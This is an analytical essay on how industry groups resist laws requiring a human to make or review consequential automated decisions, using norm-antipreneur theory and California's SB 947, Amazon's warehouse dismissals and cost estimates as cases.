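# Norm antipreneurs and industry resistance to limits on AI decision-making authority

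## Norm antipreneurs and rules that require a human decision

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped businesses from disciplining or firing workers based solely on an automated system's output, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed a narrower version on 30 September 2026, despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

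Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to score, rank and recommend. Some legislators, trade unions and campaigners want a person to keep the final say when the consequences are serious. Trade associations, firms and some governments oppose such rules or try to narrow them, mostly arguing that they would raise costs and harm innovation and competitiveness.

Scholars of international relations define a norm as a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is written into law. They call people who campaign for a new norm norm entrepreneurs, and people who defend existing arrangements against it norm antipreneurs. Here, the human-authority norm is the emerging standard that a person, not an AI system, should have the final say over consequential decisions. A human-decision requirement is a law that requires that a person make, review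 or be able to overturn a given decision. These terms are especially useful for asking whether organised resistance can stop a norm before it spreads, or only slow it down and change its wording.

### What the rules require

The Californian law covers automated decision systems. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the then-pending bill, describes these systems as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations to assist or replace human discretion. Rules about such systems vary a good deal in how much human work they require.

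A ban on sole reliance on AI demands the least, since almost any human contribution might satisfy it. Under Senate Bill 947, which Newsom signed, an employer may not dismiss a warehouse worker solely because software has marked her as too slow. Another law signed the same day similarly bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

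Mandatory review before a decision takes effect goes further, because it requires a specific person to take a specific action. Senate Bill 947 also contains a rule of this type. Xinhua reports that when an employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a consultancy's note to employers, adds that the reviewer must use information from outside the system, and gives 1 July 2027 as the date the law takes effect. Because the duty applies only when the employer relies "primarily" on the system, an employer who gave the output less weight than other evidence would fall outside it.

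Under a right to human review afterwards, the machine's decision stands unless somebody objects. If a lender's software turns down an applicant, the refusal holds, but the applicant may ask an employee to look at the file again. The best-known example of such a right is in European data protection law. Reviewing only contested cases costs firms less than reviewing every case, but it does little for people who never learn that software decided their case or who lack the time to complain.

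The last form requires a human operator to be present. For example, a rule might require every driverless lorry to carry a trained person who can take the wheel. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that a similar 2026 law requires the state's public school employees and contractors to be human. Such rules determine who fills a post but don't regulate how that person makes decisions. They are the hardest for business to accept because they remove much of the labour savings that made automation attractive.

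Some laws are hard to classify. Merchant describes another of the Californian measures as requiring that licensed healthcare workers remain the decision makers in clinical settings. The governor's office, apparently describing the same law, says that it ensures doctors and other licensed providers "can use their own professional judgment" when AI tools are used. The first description gives clinicians a duty to decide, while the second only gives them the freedom to do so, and they could presumably choose to follow the software every time. Lobbyists and legislators bargain over differences of this size. An opponent who cannot defeat a requirement may still manage to negotiate a weaker version, such as one that requires review only on request instead of in every case, or one that covers only primary reliance on a system instead of any use of it.

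### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms develop. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, with a tipping point between the first two stages.

While a norm is emerging, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rule that armies should treat medics and the wounded as neutrals to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. New norms usually have to compete with existing norms and interests. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, which in California was the state's Federation of Labor Unions,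 the sponsor of Senate Bill 947. In most cases they also need to get the norm into specific rules, which define the norm and what counts as breaking it.

A norm reaches its tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a rule of thumb, that this rarely happens before one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930 to spread to twenty states, about a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and 124 had taken up the Ottawa treaty by December.

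A norm's spread depends on which states support it as well as how many. A "critical state" is one without which the norm's purpose would suffer. France and Britain made land mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty mattered more than the support of a country with no mines. South Africa under Nelson Mandela had moral influence, especially over its neighbours. But the norm cascaded without every critical state, since the United States refused to join.

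Before the tipping point, governments adopt a norm because movements at home press them to; once a cascade begins, many adopt it without that pressure. Other states, international organisations and campaign networks praise those who conform and censure those who do not, and leaders respond because they want legitimacy, want to belong, and want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm, and hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. Much of this acceptance comes from professional training and habit, which may matter for the human-authority norm because doctors and lawyers already learn that certain judgments are theirs to make.

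Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm before it reaches that point by looking for attempts to justify violating it. American officials explained at length why they had to keep using mines in South Korea, which showed that they recognised a norm against mines, since otherwise they would have had nothing to explain. Newsom's 2025 veto offers similar but weaker evidence of a norm. He told legislators that he shared the concerns behind the bill but objected to its breadth, which suggests he thought that plain indifference to firing by algorithm would look bad.

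The one-third figure deserves some caution because Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or could predict when they would. Both of their worked examples are also norms that succeeded. They mention one failure, the international temperance campaign, which never reached a critical mass although many of its organisers had also campaigned over slavery and suffrage. They attribute this to the norm's content, because abstinence from drink lacked the cross-cultural appeal of equality and of protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm. In explaining the failure, they hardly mention the people who opposed temperance.

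### The case for studying resisters

In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, the article that set out the antipreneur concept in full, Alan Bloomfield (2015) criticises research on norms for selection bias. Researchers had mostly studied norms that succeeded, and mostly liberal ones promoted by Western activists and governments, such as human rights and arms control. The resistance they studied had therefore mostly failed. Generalising from such a sample would lead to the conclusion that resistance tends to fail, because the sample leaves out cases in which nothing changed.

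Bloomfield credits Rodger Payne with an early study of activists who tried to establish global labour standards for vulnerable workers in poor countries. They largely failed because their opponents, mainly in the developing world, answered with norms of their own, calling the campaign a Northern imposition and a new form of protectionism. Resisters can usually find a respectable principle to support their position instead of arguing from self-interest, as a trade association does when it answers a demand for human review by appealing to innovation.

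Bloomfield defines antipreneurs as actors who defend the entrenched normative status quo against challengers. He intends the term to be neutral. It can apply to anyone, including a government that resists a bad norm, and he allows that resistance is sometimes "enlightened". He considers a simple pair of opposites too crude, so he sets out four roles along a spectrum.

Pure entrepreneurs, at one end of the spectrum, belong to the same normative community (a group with similar values and overlapping identities), are committed to change, and largely agree on what the new norm should contain. Competitor entrepreneurs come from largely the same community and also want change, but they disagree about the norm's exact scope and content, so they oppose the proposed version by promoting another. Pure antipreneurs, at the opposite end, come from a radically different normative community, reject the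 need for change, and resist it without compromise. Creative resisters, nearer the middle, do not share the entrepreneurs' values either, but circumstances have forced them, or argument has partly persuaded them, to accept some minimal change while still essentially defending the status quo.

The idea of the creative resister comes from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn's work on finance after the crash of 2008, and is the part of the theory closest to business lobbying. Some global banks fought new regulation outright, with heavy lobbying, campaign donations and what Campbell-Verduyn called "vocal scaremongering strategies". Accounting firms, credit rating agencies and media corporations took a softer line and promoted "moral" financial products, both religious and environmental. Together they largely succeeded, since the reforms adjusted market-based governance without replacing it. Bloomfield concedes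 that it is hard to tell whether the softer resisters were retreating tactically or sincerely thought a little change was due. The same doubt will apply to any firm that says it supports human oversight in principle and objects only to the bill.

Not everyone accepts that defenders form a distinct type. Clifford Bob, who studied international fights over gun control and homosexuality, found that both sides built coalitions, sought out friendly forums and smeared their opponents in much the same way. He called them rival entrepreneurs. Bloomfield replies that neither issue had a heavily institutionalised status quo at the international level, so there was little to defend. This seems right, but it means the label "antipreneur" is informative about an actor's prospects only where existing arrangements are well entrenched, in formal rules or long practice.

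### Why defending is easier than changing

Where norm antipreneurs are entrenched, a norm entrepreneur has to win two arguments, first that the present arrangement causes a moral problem and then that the proposed norm would solve it. An antipreneur needs to win only one of them to preserve the status quo. Bloomfield calls such advantages for the antipreneur strategic, and they in effect put the burden of proof on whoever wants change.

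Psychology adds to the burden on people seeking change. Bloomfield draws on Jeffrey Legro, who found that most people tolerate an arrangement that works badly as long as it does not fail catastrophically. Even after a catastrophe, the old idea tends to survive unless a credible alternative with some social support already exists. Change is sure to have drawbacks, such as disruption while people learn the new system, while its benefits have yet to be seen. Defenders of the existing arrangement can therefore dismiss warnings about the problem as alarmist, and then dismiss the proposed remedy as naive.

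Formal procedures give defenders of the status quo tactical advantages. Many institutions have veto points, stages at which one actor can block a change. The clearest example is the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Other institutions require consensus or a large majority for change. Defenders can also delay change by moving a question from a hostile committee to a friendly one, reopening a debate that the other side thought closed, or cutting the budget of the body that would apply the new norm.

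A less obvious tactic is to stop precedents from accumulating. A new norm grows stronger each time somebody applies it, and one contrary case can cancel a favourable one. International law gives states many ways to prevent precedent-setting cases from arising, such as refusing the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Bloomfield disagrees here with Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who had argued that disputes over how to apply a norm typically strengthen it, because the parties learn what it means, while attacks on its moral validity weaken it. He thinks they may well be right about old norms, but that disputing how to apply a new norm can be a way to prevent it from ever being applied.

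He treats institutional advantages as "power-multipliers", which help the weak somewhat and the strong a great deal. He does not claim that defenders always win.

### Whaling and the Responsibility to Protect

Whaling shows how much it matters whether an actor is defending the status quo or trying to change it. States had hunted whales for centuries when they set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946, whose stated purpose was the orderly development of the industry. From the 1960s environmental activists attacked whaling as immoral and unsustainable, and won over former whaling powers such as the United States and Australia. But the commission could change its catch quotas only by a three-quarters vote, which protected Japan, Norway and the other whaling states. The anti-whaling side reached that majority by recruiting new members. The commission grew from 17 states in 1979 to 39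 in 1982, when it cut the commercial quota to zero.

The roles then reversed, although hardly anyone had changed their opinion. Japan now needed three-quarters of the votes to bring commercial whaling back, while Australia and New Zealand only had to defend the existing ban. Bloomfield estimated in 2015 that, with the 89 members split about evenly, Japan would need some 45 new allies. His own figures imply nearly 90, about twice as many, because overcoming a blocking group of about 44 takes three times as many votes, or 132. In 2014 the new defenders also won a case against Japan's "scientific" whaling at the International Court of Justice, which gave them a precedent. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

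The whalers lost even though the three-quarters rule favoured them, so procedure does not explain everything. Industrial chemistry had made whale oil unnecessary, and by the 1970s whale stocks were falling so fast that even the whalers saw a need for strict quotas. Bloomfield suggests in a note that the whalers recruited no allies of their own before 1982 because all of them except Japan were fairly small states, and their opponents had more diplomatic and economic weight.

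The Responsibility to Protect is the principle that governments must shield their people from mass atrocities and that other states may step in, by force as a last resort, where a government fails. Its opponents tried most of the delaying tactics within one year, and none of these required them to defend atrocities or even reject the principle. In 2007 a mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported on abuses in Darfur, in western Sudan, in language close to that of the new norm. Sudan rallied the Arab and Asian groups to block discussion of the report, and the council turned to another panel, whose report left the norm out. At the Security Council, China argued that states still understood the concept differently and that the General Assembly should go on discussing it. When Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked for a special adviser on the subject, opponents held up the funding in the General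 Assembly's budget committee until 2010.

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised intervention in Libya as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, and supporters of the norm celebrated the precedent. But NATO's campaign ended in the fall of the regime, and the country slid into chaos. More than a dozen states accused the alliance of abusing the norm. Brazil, in Bloomfield's terms a competitor entrepreneur, proposed a refined version called Responsibility while Protecting but dropped it after fierce criticism. Russia and China now had more reason to use their vetoes. By the end of 2014 more than 200,000 people had died in Syria, and no armed intervention against the government's will had taken place there. A crisis gives both sides an opportunity, and a badly executed first application may harm a new norm more than years of obstruction.

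Antipreneurs were less successful against the ban on land mines. The United States, China, Russia and India all opposed the Ottawa treaty, but Bloomfield acknowledges that they have since largely conformed to it, above all by not selling mines. Margarita Petrova, in a study of the land mine and cluster munitions treaties, goes further and argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and leading states actively drive the change. The powers that stayed outside the Ottawa treaty could not stop others from signing, whereas a minority could block everyone in the whaling commission and the Security Council. That may be the most important difference, because the value of an antipreneur's position depends on whether entrepreneurs can bypass it.

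### From states to firms

Both theories were made for states. Finnemore and Sikkink say they are concerned with standards for the behaviour of states, and most of Bloomfield's cases are about votes and vetoes that only states have. Extending the theories to trade associations is still reasonable. Finnemore and Sikkink note that legal scholars had found similar processes inside countries, such as the decline of duelling among Southern gentlemen in the United States, and the study of banks after 2008 treated companies as resisters. But several parts of the theory need adjusting.

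A state that adopts a ban on land mines must itself stop laying them, whereas legislatures adopt human-decision requirements that employers, lenders and hospitals have to follow. The rule of thumb that a norm reaches its tipping point at a third of the population therefore does not specify whether to count countries, American states or large employers. Campaigners clearly hope for a cascade among governments. In the Governor of California's announcement on the day of the signing, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that Newsom "has shown the country how we can begin to put guardrails on AI". But more governments can adopt such a law while the firms it covers treat review as a formality.

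The idea of a normative community also fits firms badly. Bloomfield's pure antipreneur has radically different values from the entrepreneur. According to Xinhua, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to Senate Bill 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties. Someone could share that objection and still agree that nobody should lose a job to an unchecked algorithm. A trade association also speaks for members whose interests may differ, such as the company that sells a scoring system and the company that would be liable for using it. It makes more sense to assign roles to firms based on what they ask for (no rule, a weaker rule or a different rule) than to guess at their values.

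Both sides can claim to defend the status quo. Automated dismissal software is recent, and no treaty or court decision entrenches its use, but employers have long been free to decide how to manage staff, and businesses can defend that freedom. Campaigners can answer that until recently a person made every dismissal decision, so human authority is the older norm and firms are promoting change. Which description fits better affects which side should have the advantages of defending the status quo.

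Firms hold no veto points of their own, so they have to persuade someone who does, such as a committee chair, a governor, a regulator or a court. Domestic law-making is in some ways easier for norm entrepreneurs than the whaling commission, since a simple majority is usually enough. The California Senate, for example, passed Senate Bill 947 by 29 votes to 9. But domestic law-making also has more points at which a bill can fail, and a bill's failure is not enough to show that business lobbying caused it. When Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, he gave his own reasons, among them that forthcoming privacy regulations already "partially covered" some of the same issues, as the law firm Mintz reported in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). Crediting opponents with a veto or an amendment requires comparing what they asked for with what changed in the text, and considering what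 else might have influenced the decision-maker.

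## The case for requiring a human decision

State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote Senate Bill 947, told the Senate's labour committee on 8 April 2026 that California was at "a moral crossroads" over whether machines should make decisions that change people's lives. He wanted people to make those decisions, using "judgment, context, and compassion", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026).

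His phrase combines two kinds of claim. Judgment and context are reasons to expect a person to decide more accurately than software, and a comparative study could prove that wrong. Compassion is a reason to want a person to decide even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Supporters often don't separate the two claims, but an opponent who cites accuracy figures has answered only the first.

### Dismissals at an Amazon warehouse

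Yvonne Fernandez, who testified for the California Federation of Labor Unions at the same hearing, used Amazon's warehouses as an example of management by algorithm. In 2018, a lawyer representing Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, about a worker who had complained about his dismissal from a Baltimore warehouse. Lecher (2019) reported the letter's contents for The Verge in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and that it "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" on that basis "without input from supervisors".

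The lawyer wrote that Amazon had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the site for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018. A company spokesperson put the number at about 300. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees in 2019, according to a longer extract from the report in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*. At a steady rate, Amazon would have dismissed more than a tenth of them each year for low productivity alone.

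*Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, from the Seattle public radio station KUOW, describes how the software triggered a warning when a worker missed targets or left a workstation without explanation. Managers asked daily about absences, such as bathroom breaks, and could stop the warning if the answer satisfied them. According to the lawyer, the system automatically fired the worker after several warnings.

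Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process and that dismissed workers could appeal. In a statement to KUOW, it said it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". It said that its outside lawyer had made an error and that it was trying to correct the record with the labour board. In the replies that Lecher and KUOW quoted, Amazon did not say how often supervisors used the override. The figure of 300 dismissals for low productivity therefore does not show how many a supervisor had considered or how many were mistaken.

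Even if Amazon's account is right, supporters of a human-decision requirement would object that supervisors could override dismissals but did not have to decide each one. A dismissal could therefore go ahead if a supervisor did nothing, which is easy in a busy warehouse.

The frequency of fully automated dismissal is harder to establish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the federation and its allies cite a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing website. In the survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all those surveyed, let it make final decisions with no human input. But the decisions included raises as well as dismissals, so the share who let AI fire people could be much lower.

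### Facts that the system never received

Shane Gusman, speaking for the Teamsters union, told the April hearing that software used with cameras that monitor drivers can report a driver as drowsy when the driver turns to watch someone who may be about to cross the road. The driver then has to persuade the employer otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a similar system in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, causing some to lose a bonus.

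The argument from these cases is that software can only use the information it receives, which often leaves out the facts that would excuse a worker. A person can find those facts and give them proper weight. Fernandez made the same point when she called an algorithm "incapable of understanding the nuances of everyday human life".

Supporters can also point to systems that fail at their basic task. The Assembly committee quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write in their book *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI "often does not work at all". It also cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who kept getting high scores from a hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

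Examples like these show that software makes mistakes, but the argument holds only if reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve almost everything, or overrule correct outputs as often as wrong ones, requiring human review will not improve decisions, however bad the software is. Accuracy data can therefore refute the argument, and research on reviewers so far is mixed. The argument also weakens as software takes in more information. A system that asked the driver why he had turned his head, and checked his answer against footage of the road, would have the information that current cameras miss.

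### Someone with the power to change the decision

A legislative analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement retells the story of Ibrahim Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. His company's computer systems locked him out, and he had to leave the building under escort. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to discover that a previous manager, whom it had recently laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Diallo got his job back but lost three weeks' pay, and he later left because his colleagues had become distant.

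The committee presents this as exactly the problem Senate Bill 947 was meant to address. The example is awkward because a person's omission caused the trouble, and the software only acted on the record it had. The bill also covers scores, classifications and recommendations, and an expired contract is not obviously any of these. But the story does show why somebody needs the authority to stop an automated process, since Diallo's manager was in the loop but lacked that authority.

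European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, makes a more general version of the argument about Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi says human intervention is meant to ensure that people do not face decisions no human can genuinely review, explain or alter. EDRi thinks this protection becomes largely symbolic if reviewers come in late, with little information, time or authority. It adds that proper review gets harder as the number of automated decisions grows.

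Similar ideas have had official support in the United States. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". California's legislature adopted the blueprint's principles by resolution in 2023. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have let workers correct the data a system used about them and appeal its decisions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

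If appeals are meant to correct errors, accuracy data can test this argument, because researchers can measure whether human reviewers or a second piece of software correct more of them. Supporters may instead value appeals because they let people make their case and hear reasons, even when the decision stands. Accuracy data can't test that claim, but the claim alone doesn't show that a human has to hear the appeal, because software could in principle take new evidence, explain its output and change it. Supporters need a further premise, for example that an explanation has value only when it comes from someone who can be held responsible for it.

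The argument also supports a weaker requirement than most campaigners want, because an employer could meet it by reviewing only the cases in which a worker objects and letting the machine decide the rest.

### Someone who can answer for it

Senator Dave Cortese, a lawyer on the labour committee, asked the bill's opponents how he was supposed to bring a machine into a disciplinary hearing. A human overseer who let an error through could testify under oath about what happened, what the data showed and whether the driver really fell asleep. Cortese reasoned that somebody has to answer for a wrongful decision, and since software cannot, a person must oversee the decision.

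Chris McCauly of the Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, replied that the state's labour commissioner could investigate complaints and enforce the law. Cortese himself acknowledged an older solution, which is to hold the employer liable. Either would let the state or a court punish a company for a bad dismissal even if no human had reviewed it. The accountability argument therefore has to rest on what a human decision-maker adds, which is a witness who can say why a particular worker lost her job. According to CalMatters, Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce told Cortese that "there should be a human in the loop" and that her objections concerned when and how.

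This argument holds even if the software improves. If a system made only one wrongful dismissal in ten thousand, that worker would still have nobody to question. A more serious problem is that the person who answers for a decision may have had little to do with it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame when a highly automated system fails. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, applies the idea to Senate Bill 947. The reviewer signs for a decision that depended mostly on a vendor's model and on a threshold that somebody else chose. Requiring a human decision could therefore make accountability worse, by moving blame from the executives who bought the system to a junior supervisor.

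Accountability is a reason to give reviewers enough time, information and authority to refuse, but it gives little support to a rule they can satisfy just by signing.

### Decisions that machines should not make even when accurate

Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, raised the moral objection in 2025, saying that "bosses should have souls". She later urged Newsom to protect "the dignity of work" by signing the new bill (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). McNerney has said that "nobody wants to be fired by a machine", at least not without people looking at the record.

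Supporters mostly state this argument as a slogan, but it seems to start from the idea that how an employer treats a worker matters separately from whether the outcome is correct. On this view, dismissal can take away a worker's income and standing, so whoever dismisses her should understand what that means and should have considered her in particular. Software can produce the right answer without doing either, so even a correct dismissal by software wrongs her in some way.

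Supporters also object to prediction on two different moral grounds. The Assembly committee quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that it will always be "morally problematic" to determine people's life chances from "inherently faulty predictions". That objection depends on the predictions being faulty, so data showing that they were accurate enough would answer it. McNerney defended a ban on using software to predict workers' behaviour by saying that "no one should be punished for things they haven't done". This objection would hold even if the predictions were perfect. But it applies equally to a manager who punishes someone on a hunch, so it is an argument against punishing people for what they might do, not for requiring a human decision.

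If software made fewer mistakes than managers, the dignity argument would still require a human decision, and some workers would lose jobs that the software would have let them keep. Supporters who rely on dignity have to accept this, and it is not clear that the workers concerned would agree. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) pointed to polls in which workers across the political spectrum favour safeguards. But workers can favour safeguards and still want the most accurate decision, and the polls may partly reflect a belief that people decide better.

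The idea that bosses should have souls also gives no test for which decisions need a person and which, like declining a card payment, few people mind leaving to a machine. In practice, legislators have drawn the line by how serious the consequences are. This seems sensible, but it leaves room for bargaining over cases such as a written warning or a cut in shifts. A human decision can also involve little compassion, as when a supervisor approves a list of dismissals in a few seconds.

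### Authority that is hard to take back

EDRi treats Article 22 as both a protection for individuals and a "systemic limit" on automation as a way of governing people, intended to stop automated decisions from becoming normal in areas such as employment, credit and welfare. It also worries that a company that designs its service around automated decisions can later argue that automation is necessary because the service depends on it. EDRi raises this objection to a proposed change to EU law, but it applies more widely. For example, a lender that no longer employs loan officers would have to recruit and train new ones before it could return to human decisions.

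People can give up authority in this way without anyone deciding that they should. The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where humans stop exercising appropriate oversight of AI systems, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

The most prominent recent appeal to this reasoning came from the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told the House of Commons liaison committee on 30 November 2026 that countries should agree on a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he thinks the world may be approaching a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants an agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Its first guardrail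 would be that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

Burnham's case for acting early rests on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026). The institute's leaders are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warn that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it "is already under way". If so, a government that waits for proof may act too late to have much effect.

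Burnham and the Californian campaigners use similar language to ask for different things. McNerney says that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", and Gonzalez wants workers to control the technology without "being controlled by it". Burnham was talking about the most advanced AI systems and did not propose that a person should make every decision about a job or a loan. A company could meet his first guardrail by keeping the ability to switch off its dismissal software, even if the software decided every case. His statement is good evidence that a head of government supports human control, but much weaker evidence of support for requiring human decisions. He also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is a claim about who has the right to decide, whether or not they decide well.

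If anything, high accuracy strengthens the worry that authority will be hard to take back, because people will hand over more decisions to software that works well. The argument can still be tested against other evidence, since it implies that organisations will find automation difficult to reverse. Amazon abandoned a plan to automate hiring in 2015 after finding that the system excluded women, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. So a company can change course, but Amazon did so before it depended on the system. A better test would be an employer or public agency that had relied on automated decisions for years and then tried to give them back to people.

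## The business case against: cost, innovation and competitiveness

Business groups in California have mostly avoided defending decisions made by machines alone. When an Assembly committee heard Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, employers' representatives accepted a human in the loop, as Webster (2025) reported in The Business Journal. They objected to the number of notices, the appeals procedure, the definition of the software, and the inclusion of independent contractors and smaller firms. They added that employers sometimes need to rely on automated systems for safety.

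A rule can serve a good purpose and still cost more than it is worth. Opponents argue that human review uses up the savings from automation, that loosely drafted rules discourage useful software, and that firms under strict rules lose business to competitors elsewhere.

### The billion-dollar estimate

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) warned that Senate Bill 7 could cost employers more than $1 billion a year, and its advocate, Hoffman, called the bill "a rush to judgment". The cost figure comes from Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), which a foundation affiliated with the chamber commissioned. Encina estimated the annual cost at between $524 million and $1.05 billion.

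Encina started with the 10.7 million Californians who work in businesses with at least 50 employees. It estimated that 3.4 million of them are considered for promotion each year, and that 2.4 million workers in management, finance and sales could receive bonuses. It assumed that 5% of each group would appeal, and that each appeal would take a staff member 6 to 12 hours to collect and review the records, confer with management and issue a decision. It also assumed that 2% of the 10.7 million would ask to see or correct their data, and that each request would take 12 to 24 hours. On these assumptions, employers would need 2,155 to 4,311 more human resources staff, at about $243,000 each with benefits.

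On these assumptions, human appeals account for only about 40% of the total, or $210 million to $421 million, and data requests account for the rest. A law requiring human appeals but not access to the data would therefore have cost less than half as much. The full amount is $49 to $97 a year for each of the 10.7 million workers.

Several of Encina's choices raise the estimate. It treated every promotion in these firms as one that might involve software, without estimating how many do, and it priced every hour of work at a human resources manager's salary. Other choices lower the estimate. The 3.4 million figure is 31.5% of the workforce in question, the share who had won a promotion in the past year according to the survey Encina used. It therefore counts appeals from people who were promoted and leaves out those who were passed over, who have more reason to appeal. Encina also left out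 dismissals and discipline, the decisions campaigners talk about most.

CalChamber called the analysis "decidedly conservative" because it assumed that so few workers would request their data. But Encina gave no evidence for either the 2% or the 5%, and the total is directly proportional to both. It also subtracted nothing for the mistakes that appeals would correct. The estimate shows that a right of appeal could cost hundreds of millions of dollars across a state as large as California, but it does not reliably show whether the true figure is nearer $100 million or $1 billion.

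### What review costs one employer

Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year with software, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one, at a cost of $50 an hour. Reviewing every decision would take 25,000 hours, which is work for about twelve full-time employees, and would cost $1.25 million, or $12.50 per decision.

Suppose 20% of the decisions go against the person concerned, and 5% of those people object. The table shows how the cost depends on which decisions the law requires a human to review.

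| Decisions reviewed | Reviews a year | Time for each | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 15 minutes | 25,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Adverse only | 20,000 | 15 minutes | 5,000 | $250,000 |
| Contested only | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 250 | $12,500 |
| Contested only, in depth | 1,000 | 6 hours | 6,000 | $300,000 |

If every review takes 15 minutes, reviewing only contested decisions costs 1% as much as reviewing all of them. But an appeal usually takes longer than a routine check because somebody has to hear the other side. The last row assumes six hours per appeal, the lower of Encina's figures. At that length, hearing 1,000 appeals costs more than giving all 20,000 adverse decisions a 15-minute review. Legislators who choose review on request to save money may therefore save less than they expect.

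The efficiency argument rests on comparing these costs with what automation saves. If a person without software would need 30 minutes per decision, the software saves $2.5 million in labour. A 15-minute review of every decision cancels half of that saving, while reviewing only adverse decisions cancels a tenth. If a careful reviewer needs the full 30 minutes, because she has to read the same file as someone deciding from scratch, reviewing every decision cancels the whole saving and the company still has to pay for the software.

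The cost argument is strongest against the thorough review that supporters want. A company can protect its savings by allowing two minutes per case, which cuts the cost of reviewing every case to about $167,000, but a reviewer can do little in that time except approve. A law that requires human review but sets no standard for thoroughness will probably be cheap to comply with and may not change many decisions.

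Whether human review is worth the money depends on how often it corrects decisions and how much is at stake in them. If reviewers rightly overturn 2% of all decisions, each correction costs $625. That is far less than the several months' wages a wrongly dismissed worker could lose, but more than the amount at stake in most disputes about a single shift. If they rightly overturn 0.1%, each correction costs $12,500. Opponents also say that human reviewers can make decisions worse, in which case the money is wasted.

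For some decisions, individual review is impractical. Jordan Crenshaw, who leads technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, gave the example of ride-hailing at a conference in July 2025. He said that banning AI from these apps would force companies to have a person assign each driver to each passenger (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation*, 2025). A rule about dismissals would not affect how drivers are assigned, so the example is an argument only against very broad rules. Crenshaw contrasted it with hiring, where he thought it made sense to limit exclusive reliance on an algorithm.

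### The privacy regulator's figures

The official cost estimates come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. In 2024 it proposed rules for automated decisionmaking technology. Businesses that used this technology for significant decisions would have to tell people, explain how it worked, and let them opt out. A business could choose to let people appeal to a qualified human decision-maker instead of offering the opt-out.

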